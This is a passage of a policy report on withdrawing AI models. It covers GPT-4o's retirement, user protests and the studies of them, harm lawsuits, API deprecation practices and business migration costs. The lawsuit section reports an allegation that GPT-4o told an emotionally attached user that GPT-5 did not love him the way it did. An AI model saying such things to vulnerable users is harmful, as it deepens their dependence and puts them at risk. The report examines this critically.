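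Many users had found GPT-5 cold, so OpenAI also gave its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, more personality and let users pick a style such as "Friendly" or adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers were. This did not satisfy the people who still used GPT-4o. They told Quiroz-Gutierrez and others that GPT-5.2 was not on the same wavelength, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the relationships they had formed with the old model. The changes probably made the retirement easier by persuading other users to leave GPT-4o earlier. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT too, on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

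Advance notice seems to have mattered less than Altman's promise of it suggested. Users could no longer complain that the model had vanished overnight, and they had time to save conversations or try alternatives. But opponents also used the two weeks to organise. An earlier retirement at Anthropic supports the view that notice reduces conflict without preventing grief. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would retire three Claude 3 models and shut off access about two months later. Platformer describes a mock funeral in San Francisco on 2 August that drew around 200 people, but no revolt comparable to the one OpenAI faced the following week. The comparison is loose because Claude had far fewer users.

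OpenAI was also better prepared. In August it had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome an upgrade, as Altman admitted at the dinner. In January its staff expected some people to be upset and planned how to announce the retirement respectfully. A company that has planned for a protest has less reason to change its mind when one comes. Because the smaller user base, the warmer replacement, the notice and the preparation coincided, it is impossible to tell from one successful removal how much each contributed.

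### Lawsuits over harm linked to GPT-4o

Although customers who threaten to leave push a developer to keep a model, people who say it injured them push for its withdrawal, and by early 2026 many of them were in court. Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, counted nearly a dozen suits in which plaintiffs blamed GPT-4o for delusions, self-harm or deaths. In the week before the removal, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing.

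One of the suits directly concerns the restoration. The family of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man who died by suicide, sued in January. According to Dupré, he had become deeply attached to GPT-4o and stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced it. When GPT-4o returned, he told it that he had felt a loss, and it replied that GPT-5 did not love him the way it did. The family's claims are unproven allegations, and no one can know what would have happened if OpenAI had kept the model offline. But the suit shows that restoring a withdrawn model can carry a legal risk, which O'Brien and colleagues do not include in their list of the drawbacks of removing a model.

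The evidence does not establish that the lawsuits ended GPT-4o. Lawyers for the plaintiffs told the Wall Street Journal that they had pushed OpenAI to act, but they have an interest in saying so. OpenAI has the opposite interest, since saying publicly that it withdrew the model because it was dangerous could help the plaintiffs, so its silence is weak evidence either way. The reported internal discussions suggest that harm mattered to the decision, but OpenAI could have worried about harm without being sued. The judge's consolidation order cannot have prompted the retirement, because OpenAI had already announced it.

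The evidence of harm is also less clear than the number of cases suggests. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of the 300 or so cases of chatbot-related delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for fifteen months, so it would probably account for most cases even if it were no riskier than others. Some users credit it with keeping them alive. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he called its removal "evil". Withdrawing a model to protect vulnerable people can distress some of them, which is one argument for the message-by-message routing that OpenAI tried first.

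The litigation continued after OpenAI retired the model, since the claims concern what the model did before then. The families' cases were still before a San Francisco court in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against the company, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted five new private complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

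### Undoing a removal that worked

Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT was not technically hard, because OpenAI could reach every copy of the model there and withdraw it without breaking services that depended on it. In August the model disappeared from each account as GPT-5 arrived, and the breakdown that day was in GPT-5's switching software. OpenAI could as easily have left GPT-4o off, but brought it back because customers were angry.

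The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* refers to "two failed attempts" to get rid of the model, although it describes the second as a permanent shutdown. The first failed only in that OpenAI changed its mind about paying users, when Altman granted what users on Reddit were asking for. For a government, this is a different problem from a technical failure. More engineers or a longer deadline would not have kept GPT-4o offline in August, but an order barring OpenAI from restoring it might have.

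Neither episode showed whether OpenAI could remove GPT-4o everywhere, because OpenAI never tried. It kept the model available through its API throughout, and any company could offer it to the public in its own app. In August, Willison expected some ChatGPT users to move to such services. In February, Quiroz-Gutierrez found people using the API to train a substitute that they could run on their own computers. They could only make an imitation because they didn't have the original weights, but OpenAI would have no way to switch it off.

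Some campaigners now want OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a proposal that a user called BlueBeba published on 7 October 2026. BlueBeba asks OpenAI to release the finished model under a suitable licence and keep the training data and methods private. BlueBeba argues that OpenAI would then not have to keep running a model it considers obsolete. OpenAI would also be unable to withdraw GPT-4o or route a person in crisis to something safer.

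## What studies of the GPT-4o protests found

Users who wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o posted on the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o. Researchers analysed these posts, compared them with discussion on Reddit, interviewed people who treat chatbots as companions, and tested whether newer models really are less empathetic. A government considering an order to withdraw a popular model could learn from this research what people would object to, but much less about how many would object or whom they would blame.

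### Attachment and work

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published under the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed the model and then restored it. Two people read every post and applied any of ten codes that fitted, such as one for treating the model as a companion. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment, 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6% expressed both. Almost three in five posts received no code.

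Lai describes instrumental dependency mainly as reliance on GPT-4o for work, and some posts fit that description. One person who had used the model as a creative partner called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". But only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were coded for productivity and automation, and only one for relying on the model to make decisions. The other instrumental posts, at least 136 of 192, apparently counted because they were coded for "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected, validated and understood. Much of the 13% of posts counted as instrumental is therefore closer to attachment than to work.

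Users were often attached to a particular character they had developed in conversation with GPT-4o. One user wrote of a companion called Rui that "he's not Rui" without the model. A participant interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described how emotionally dependent they had become on ChatGPT and recalled the shock of August 2025.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers a broader group than the people drawn to a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o. The study used a language model to classify how people felt about the AI models they mentioned in 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI products. After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models was 10.3 percentage points higher than before, and the share of positive posts was 3.5 points lower. Complaints about forced upgrades and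 removed features increased, as did reports of worse performance and disrupted writing and coding routines. Work seems to have mattered more to this broader group than to people posting under the hashtag.

Part of this change was probably a reaction to GPT-5's own faults. A launch can provoke as much anger even when no model is withdrawn. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, negative posts rose by 16 points, largely because many new users ran into errors and downtime. Opinion of OpenAI's models partly recovered after GPT-5.1.

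### Lost choice and the language of rights

Lai also asked why private disappointment had turned into collective protest, and suspected that the cause was the loss of choice. To test this, Lai searched the posts for words and phrases from several lists. One list contained complaints about lost choice, from mild ("suddenly changed") through explicit ("no option") to coercive ("forced"). Another contained terms related to rights, such as "consent" and "democracy", and a third contained terms for grief and betrayal.

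Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% also used rights language, compared with 14.9% of the other posts, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). The difference for grief and betrayal was smaller, and its confidence interval included no difference. Lai sees this as consistent with reactance, a psychological theory that people resist when someone takes away a freedom they thought they had.

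These figures are only associations between words that appear in the same post. Losing a choice may have led people to think about their rights, but people who already cared about users' rights would also be more likely to describe the removal as a loss of choice. Long posts also have more room for words from both lists. A few prolific writers could have affected the result too, because ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts and one account wrote 79 posts.

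Lai checked the word list for lost choice against the judgement of human readers and found that it caught only about a tenth of the posts in which they saw such a complaint. The readers found about eight of these posts for every post that the search flagged. The "other" posts in the comparison therefore included many complaints about lost choice in less predictable words, and we can't tell whether a better search would have made the association stronger or weaker.

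The most striking result, and the least certain, is that 16 of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording (51.6%) used rights language. Even if 31 different people wrote them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 68%. Among the 41 posts that stated the loss of choice plainly, without words such as "forced", the rate was 14.6%, no higher than among the remaining posts, so the apparent jump depends entirely on the 31. The word lists for the two categories may also overlap. Lai gives "removed without consent" as an example of coercive wording and "consent" as an example of rights language, so one phrase could put a post in both groups. Lai calls the pattern suggestive rather than definitive.

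### Reasons and demands over eight months

Wu, an independent researcher, collected a much larger set of 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. The posts date from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes GPT-4o's final retirement, and 57,419 of them contained enough text to interpret. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, sorted those posts using rules Wu had written. It found a reason for keeping GPT-4o, or for opposing changes to it, in 22,879 posts, and could assign up to two reasons to each.

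| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of working together | 11.4% |

As in Lai's sample, posts cited practical help much less often than the relationship with the model or the model's manner. Many people gave reasons that had little to do with their own experience, such as users' rights. Over a third of the posts that cited users' rights gave no other reason.

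Wu classified demands separately and found that 27,560 posts made at least one. The most common, in 46% of these posts, was for OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, while 42% asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o or keep it available. About a fifth objected to interference with the model's behaviour, such as the rerouting of emotional messages, and a similar share asked for more control over the choice of model. Demands for fair notice and adequate replacements appeared in 12%, for long-term preservation or independent use in 3.5%, and for compensation in just over 1%.

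In more than half of the posts containing a demand, users did not ask for access to GPT-4o, although the hashtag they used was itself a demand for it. A government that ordered a model's removal could not satisfy users who wanted the model back, but it could address some of the other complaints by publishing its reasons and requiring a reasonable transition.

Of the interpretable posts, 2.32% were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. This is poor evidence that few people moved, because each post was assigned only one theme, so a passing mention of Claude or Gemini did not count. People who had switched to another service also had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

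The machine coding also needs more checking. Wu has so far tested only the classification of reasons, by comparing one human reader's labels for 200 posts with the majority label from five language models. Agreement on the six reasons in the table ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody has yet checked the themes or demands this way, so their percentages are provisional. Almost 23% of the interpretable posts fitted none of the themes.

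### Japanese and English reactions

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, more than 90% of them from X. Attachment to GPT-4o appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers more often posted jokes, insults or criticism of OpenAI's behavior. Only six posts across both languages complained about performance.

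Naito attributes the difference to a greater emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture, but did not measure how individual writers saw themselves. The search for "4o" may instead have reached different communities in the two languages. Naito classified the posts with help from GPT-5 and personally settled the 27 disagreements between them. A few wrong labels could not explain such a large difference, but two days of posts are not enough to show that Japanese users in general were more attached to the model.

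Hosted models usually serve many countries at once. If the difference is real, an order that took a model offline worldwide might cause the most distress in a country whose government had no part in issuing it.

### Whether newer models had less empathy

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small GPT-5 model. A clinical psychologist scripted the user's side of 14 conversations, including one with a grieving person and one with a lonely retiree who becomes dependent on the chatbot. Each model went through every conversation five times, and an automated tool scored each of the 2,100 resulting answers from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

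Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, differences small enough to be due to chance. Crisis recognition, however, improved from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while the safety of advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28 because the newer model more often answered questions better left to a professional. The models differed most on crisis recognition in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, where GPT-4o's score dropped to 3.6 in the early exchanges and GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

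This result does not rule out a real change that users noticed. All three models scored near the top of the empathy scale, so a difference between them would have been hard to detect. The scoring tool belongs to the first author's company, and no human experts checked its scores against their own. The test also used scripted messages sent through the API, whereas the protesters were comparing versions of GPT-4o and its successors in ChatGPT. A clinical measure of empathy might not capture the conversational style that many of them said they missed.

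Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it occasionally gave an unusually moving answer that people remembered. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and users did not become as devoted to it. Keeman and Keeman's explanation is that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini. This is possible, although ChatGPT offered it until the day OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

The finding about crises matters more for a government than the one about empathy. If it holds in real conversations, the protesters were defending a model that was worse at detecting when some of them were in danger. Users would have been unlikely to notice this, because someone in a crisis can't easily judge whether a chatbot has detected it.

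### Rebuilding GPT-4o

Lai found few posts about moving to another service, and suggests that users believed their companion could exist only in GPT-4o. But six participants interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) had moved a companion from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Le Chat, Gemini or a model on their own computer. Most participants also used "anchor words", familiar phrases that they repeated after an update to bring back the old personality. One participant said that their companion said the same things on Grok as before, "maybe a little less poetic". A member of the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), however, thought that what they wanted from a companion made a transfer to GPT-5 almost impossible.

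Moving a companion in this way transfers only a description of it. The new model imitates the companion using instructions and perhaps old conversations. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on more ambitious attempts, in which people made their own versions of GPT-4o.

Users can build their own version of GPT-4o through the API in two ways. They can use a private chat program that sends messages to GPT-4o, which works only while OpenAI serves the model. Or they can save many of GPT-4o's answers and train a smaller, downloadable model to write similar ones, a technique called distillation. Such a copy generally picks up tone and phrasing more easily than knowledge or skill. Quiroz-Gutierrez does not report how closely any of the homemade versions resembled GPT-4o.

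How much such copies matter depends on why a government wanted the model withdrawn. An amateur imitation could well reproduce a manner that encourages emotional dependence, but probably wouldn't have an advanced ability to break into computer networks.

Hope of a return may also keep people from adjusting. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analyzed five Reddit communities and found that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more sense of closure. OpenAI's reversal in August had given GPT-4o's users good reason to think that protest could work again. A government suspension might have a similar effect if it left open whether the model would return.

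### What the protests show about political cost

Naito argues that attachment gives regulators less time to act, because people who have come to see a model as a companion will experience any later intervention as a loss. OpenAI's retreat in August 2025 fits this argument. Its decision to hold firm on the February 2026 retirement fits less well, especially since Wu found that posting peaked around then, at a higher level than in August. The volume of protest was evidently a poor predictor of whether it would succeed.

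Lai's sample also cannot show that talk of rights persuaded OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, because most of the nine days Lai studied came after 8 August, when Altman promised to restore the model.

The samples are also a weak basis for estimating how many people objected. The accounts in Wu's sample posted about ten times each on average. Even if every account belonged to a different person who still used GPT-4o in January 2026, they would have been between 0.8% and 5.5% of its estimated 114,000 to 800,000 daily users. The other users may have been sad, indifferent or glad of the change. None of these researchers measured cancelled subscriptions, letters to politicians or votes, which would be more direct evidence of commercial or political damage.

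A small group can still cause political trouble for a government if its members care intensely and most other people are not paying attention. The GPT-4o protesters kept posting for eight months, and many expressed their grief as demands for fair procedure, which politicians and courts are used to handling. This makes it plausible that people would organise against a government order to withdraw a model, but does not show how strong their opposition would be.

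Distress among users could be a separate harm of withdrawing a model. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions on which a company removed or changed an AI companion, and analyses the 19 with enough Reddit data. It compares language in the relevant forums from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it, using three unrelated forums to allow for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose by about 10% when an event began. The odds of suicidal language rose by about 12%, though the 95% interval for that estimate includes no change. Automated classifiers labelled the posts, so these figures are not rates of illness. A government that ordered a removal should still expect reports of suicidal users, even if the removal prevented more harm than it caused.

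Practical help seems to reduce some of the distress. The immediate increase in lonely language was larger when companies offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. Do and colleagues found no comparable immediate difference between events that companies had properly explained in advance and those they had not. The comparison is imprecise because it covers only 19 events, but it suggests that a government should require companies to provide more than an announcement.

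### Anger at a company and anger at a government

Much of the protest targeted OpenAI. Of the 598 replies in Lai's sample, 231 were to Altman and 60 to the company's account. People complained as customers who had paid for a choice of models, and some accused OpenAI of greed. Those complaints would make less sense if a government had ordered the removal because it considered the model dangerous. Users might then sympathise with the developer and blame the government.

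Grief would probably carry over more easily, because people who lose a companion feel that loss whoever made the decision. Lai's figures slightly support this. Language of grief and betrayal appeared in 15.3% of posts that explicitly described a loss of choice and 13.6% of the rest, so it does not seem to have depended much on feeling forced.

Reactance, or resistance to losing a choice, could be stronger or weaker when a government orders a model's withdrawal than when a company decides on it. Customers who dislike one company's decision can switch to another, while a national ban might cover every provider. But an order with published reasons and a right of appeal could seem fairer than an overnight product change.

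These studies do not test whether users who were angry at a company's decision would also be angry if a government had ordered the change. Safety or regulatory compliance was a reason for 15 of the 30 events that Do and colleagues studied, but they did not examine whether the reason affected users' reactions. That category also combines companies' own safety decisions with responses to legal pressure and app store rules. Anecdotal evidence suggests that a safety reason does not prevent distress. Character.AI, a companion service, barred under-18s from open-ended chat after a teenager's suicide, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that several users called the ban "absolute hell". But the company imposed that ban itself. Researchers could test the effect of a government order directly by describing the same removal to two randomly chosen groups of users, telling one that the developer chose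 it and the other that a government ordered it, and comparing their reactions.

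## Scheduled retirements and the businesses that build on a model

The GPT-4o protests came mostly from people who talked to the model in ChatGPT. Businesses that use models through an API lose them more often and with less publicity, because developers retire old versions on a schedule. Anthropic retired eight models from its API between January and November 2026. Such retirements are the most common evidence that a developer can withdraw a model from paying customers. But developers nearly always give notice and offer a newer replacement, and customers might get neither if a government ordered the withdrawal.

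### How much notice customers get

OpenAI and Anthropic retire models from their own APIs. Google does the same on its Gemini API for developers, and Google Cloud runs a separate service for large companies. Microsoft sells models from OpenAI and others on its Azure cloud, and when it launches a model it normally sets a retirement date 18 months ahead. Amazon's Bedrock service applies the rules in AWS's *Model lifecycle* to models launched there since 7 September 2026, and a legacy policy to the rest.

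| Service | Minimum notice | After the date | Automatic upgrade | Extension | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail | No | Dedicated capacity, in some cases | 18 Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail (error 404) | No | None offered | 3 Dec 2026 |
| Google, Gemini API | None stated | Requests fail or go to a newer model | For some models | None offered | 25 Oct 2026 |
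| Google Cloud | None stated | Requests usually fail (error 404) | Only for aliases | None on request | 1 May 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days; 30 for previews | Requests fail (error 410) unless upgraded | For standard deployments | None on request | 18 May 2026 |
| AWS Bedrock, newer models | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail | No | By private arrangement with the developer | 14 Nov 2026 |
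| AWS Bedrock, older models | 6 months | Requests fail | No | By private arrangement with the developer | 4 Nov 2026 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on Anthropic's own API on 30 November 2026. It will run on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, though the price may rise from 8 January. For older models, Bedrock's notice period ends with at least three months of "public extended access", during which the developer can charge more. The software blog Barking Iguana lists the extended price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the original price. Higher prices give customers a reason to stop using a model before it is retired.

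Most services also close an old model to new customers before they remove it. Microsoft does this 12 months after launch, and Google Cloud does it one month before retirement. Bedrock does it when the notice period begins, and may also cut off existing customers who have not used the model for 15 days. The final removal therefore affects only customers who were still using the model.

### When notice is shorter than promised

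OpenAI appears to have given less notice for retiring GPT-4o than its own policy promises. On 14 October 2026, it gave 92 days' notice that the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models would shut down on 14 January 2027. These were ordinary, generally available models, for which OpenAI promises at least six months' notice unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave the full six months for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and its list of shutdowns gives no reason for the difference.

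Amazon has also shortened its notice in some regions. In Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, AWS gave Claude 3 Haiku legacy status on 10 October 2026 and set its end date for 13 November, 34 days later. Customers there might have expected this, because AWS had been phasing out the model in other regions since March.

Anthropic has kept to its 60-day minimum notice but no longer gives much more. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 in January 2025 and for Claude 3 Opus that June. It has given between 60 and 62 days in each of its six announcements since December 2025.

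Google can withdraw models from its Gemini API much faster. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a finished product on 13 August 2026, at an introductory price that was to last until the end of the year. On 8 October, 56 days later, Google deprecated the model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 18 September Google said that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice, but on 2 November it deprecated two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash.

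These periods are still generous compared with the best-known early case. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told customers that it would shut down Codex, an early code-writing model, three days later. (The coding agent that OpenAI now sells as Codex is a different product.) Researchers objected that nobody would be able to reproduce studies that had used the model. OpenAI went ahead with the commercial shutdown but agreed to keep the model available to researchers who applied through an access programme. This shows that a developer can remove a model for most customers and keep it for a group with a good reason to need it, and a government order could allow the same kind of exception.

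A provider can change or depart from its published notice period, so the policy would do little to stop a state that wanted a model withdrawn sooner. Microsoft already reserves the right to an "emergency retirement" with shorter notice if a model has security or compliance problems, and OpenAI has a similar exception that also applies to GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model sold on Bedrock. Large customers may have contracts that promise them more than the published policy does.

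### Failing or switching

On most services, software that still calls a retired model gets an error, so the customer finds out at once. Google increasingly redirects these calls to another model instead.

Since 1 December 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged the newer model's prices, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements. Google gave 29 days' notice and warned of several incompatibilities. For example, the new model does not accept some settings that programmers used to control the old one, so software that relies on them could still break.

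Microsoft lets customers choose whether a standard deployment upgrades as soon as a new default version appears, upgrades only when the old version retires, or never upgrades and stops working on the retirement date. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o from standard deployments on 31 March 2026, it moved those deployments to GPT-5.1, which it had to add to eight regions to do so. Customers who pay for reserved capacity, which Microsoft calls provisioned deployments, must move their deployments themselves.

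Redirecting requests to a replacement model can cause problems that take longer to notice. According to baeke.info's (2026) account of Microsoft's migration advice, the new model may write longer and more cautious summaries, leave out fields that other software expects, or use its tools in a different order, all without causing an error. Users may notice these changes before the company's monitoring detects them.

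Redirection could make a compelled withdrawal easier to carry out. A developer ordered to remove a model within a day could send its traffic to an older one, and most customers' software would keep working in some form. This depends on whether the government accepts the older model and whether that model is good enough for the work.

Resellers sometimes make up for short notice by redirecting requests. Databricks, a data company that offers other developers' models, aims to give its customers 30 days' notice of a retirement. If a developer announces a retirement only two weeks ahead, Databricks redirects requests to a similar model for another two weeks before letting them fail. It can do this only if the replacement costs the same and works with existing software.

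Other intermediaries can only pass on the warning. Make, which connects business apps into automated routines, told its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any routine using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date until they picked another model. Anthropic emails its API customers about retirements but can't email the businesses those customers serve, so a small firm may not know which model its software supplier uses until something stops working.

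### The end of `chatgpt-4o-latest`

The retirement of `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the alias that gave API customers ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, was ordinary. On 18 November 2025, OpenAI notified developers that it would remove the alias on 17 February 2026, 91 days later, and recommended `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` instead. At least one developer on OpenAI's forum mistakenly thought the notice covered GPT-4o mini, a separate model.

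For the next three months the alias worked as before. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI was steering developers towards GPT-5.1 for most new work. Customers could test it alongside the old model and switch when they were ready. On 17 February, four days after GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT, requests using the alias began to fail.

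A business that followed OpenAI's recommendation could soon have to switch models again. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule listed its version of the GPT-5.1 chat model for retirement on 29 June, little more than four months after `chatgpt-4o-latest`. A business that always wants the model behind a consumer chatbot has to expect to move several times a year.

In December 2026, OpenAI's API still offers two dated snapshots of GPT-4o, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. OpenAI plans to shut both down on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna in their place. The original May 2024 snapshot is not among the models awaiting shutdown, most likely because OpenAI has already removed it.

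Microsoft scheduled all three snapshots to retire from Azure on 1 October 2026. But customers who had trained their own versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o snapshot can run them there until 1 October 2027, almost nine months after OpenAI switches off that snapshot on its own service.

### What a business has to do

Changing the model's name in a program takes a minute. Microsoft can move a customer's reserved capacity to a new model in 20 to 30 minutes without downtime. Most of the work is checking whether the new model does the job as well as the old one and correcting what it does differently.

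The business first has to find every place where it uses the model. Anthropic lets customers download a record of their usage, broken down by model and by each application's API key. The record won't show models inside software that the business buys from others.

The company then has to adapt its prompts, the written instructions its software sends with each request. It may have spent months adjusting a prompt to one model's habits, for instance by adding "do not speculate about the cause" because the old model kept doing so. The new model may not need the warning, or may follow it so strictly that it leaves out causes the customer stated plainly. The program around the prompt may need changes too. Since 21 October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's API has rejected requests that set the temperature, a control for how varied a model's answers are, so a company may have to remove a setting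 it has used for years. *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, recommends testing separately for such interface changes and for changes in how the model behaves.

A business tests behaviour by running the same requests through the old and new models. OpenAI advises comparing the quality of the answers, their speed and their cost. Google's *Gemini migration guide* also recommends a load test, to check that the new model can handle the usual volume, and more work on the prompts if quality has dropped. A company that never wrote down what counted as a good answer from the old model has to do that first.

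The time for testing a replacement can be shorter than the notice period. Microsoft waits until 90 to 120 days before a model retires to name the official replacement, because a better one might appear. Customers with reserved capacity in one region may be able to test the replacement there for only about 30 days.

In a regulated industry, the people who approved the old model may also have to approve the new one. A hospital or a bank may have recorded test results, privacy checks and a named person's signature for one specific version, and these don't automatically cover its successor. The time needed for approval depends on the organisation, and model providers don't allow for it in their notice periods.

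Fine-tuned versions are the hardest to replace. A business fine-tunes a model by training it further on the business's own examples, which adjusts the model's weights. The adjustments fit only the original model, so when the provider retires that model, the business has to repeat the training on another one. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same day as the model they were built on.

OpenAI is also closing the self-service system that customers use to fine-tune models. It stopped accepting new customers for fine-tuning in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will also be unable to start new training. A business with a fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose it eight days later, on 14 January. It can then try to get the same results from a standard model with better prompts, or take its training examples to another provider.

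### An illustrative migration

Suppose an insurer uses the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to summarise claims, receives OpenAI's notice on 14 October 2026 and starts work the same day. The notice and shutdown dates are real, but the stages and their lengths are invented.

| Stage | Length | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Find every program that uses the model | 1 week | 21 October |
| Run 500 old claims through both models and compare the summaries | 2 weeks | 4 November |
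| Rewrite prompts and code | 3 weeks | 25 November |
| Repeat the tests, with claims staff reading a sample | 2 weeks | 9 December |
| Get approval from the legal, privacy and risk teams | 2 weeks | 23 December |
| Move traffic across gradually | 1 week | 30 December |

The work takes 11 weeks, or 77 days, which leaves 15 days to spare. Six months' notice would have left more than three months. With 60 days' notice, Anthropic's minimum, the old model would have stopped working on 13 December, while the approvals were still under way. The insurer would then have had to summarise claims by hand for about two weeks or use a model its staff had not approved.

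With 29 days' notice, as Google gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the deadline would have arrived while the prompts were still being rewritten. Redirecting requests to another model would have kept the summaries coming, but the insurer would have barely tested that model.

If the insurer had been using a fine-tuned version and had needed four more weeks to prepare examples and retrain, the job would have taken 105 days and finished on 27 January, 13 days after the shutdown. A larger team could do some stages at the same time, but a firm that reviews every model change at a monthly meeting could take much longer. If the model disappeared without notice, the insurer would have to do all of this work after its software had stopped, or skip some of it.

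### How tied firms are to one provider

Little independent research measures what such migrations cost, and most figures come from companies that sell models or invest in firms that do. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in mid-2025, and 37% said their company used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, surveyed 150 technical leaders that summer. Two thirds said they had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider in the previous year, 23% had made no change, and 11% had switched providers.

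Both surveys are small, more than a year old and probably weighted towards early adopters of AI. Their results are consistent if companies use different models for different jobs. A company that writes code with Claude and answers customers with GPT has two providers but no tested substitute for either. Its staff would save some time by already knowing how to buy the other model, but they would still have to adapt and test it for the new job.

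Companies may stay with their provider because moving is expensive, or because its next model is good enough. Menlo's figures on switching don't separate these two reasons, so they can't show how many companies would be unable to leave if they had to.

The retirement record has the same limitation. OpenAI and Anthropic recommend only their own models as replacements, so a customer who follows their advice keeps the same account and contract and much of the same code. Routine retirements are therefore good evidence that businesses can switch models within a provider, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle an order that removed a developer's best model, with no newer replacement, or all of its models at once.

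### Keeping the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. To bring a retired model back, Anthropic would need enough suitable machines to load the weights onto and software that can still run them.

Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and keeps the transcripts. It first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral, but they included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for people moving between models.

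Preservation matters to a government because it makes a mistaken withdrawal reversible. If officials act on incomplete evidence and later tests show the model was safe, the developer can restore exactly what it removed.

But restoring the model would not return its customers to their earlier position. The insurer that finished its migration on 30 December would have new prompts, test results and approvals, all for the replacement. If GPT-4o came back in March, the insurer would have to repeat much of that work to use it.

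## National orders against ChatGPT and Grok

The withdrawals described so far were the developers' own decisions, and most came with notice. Governments have also acted against chatbots, suddenly but only within their own borders. In the spring of 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to make ChatGPT unavailable in the country for four weeks. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people. xAI itself withdrew only part of one function, and did so in stages.

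### The Italian order

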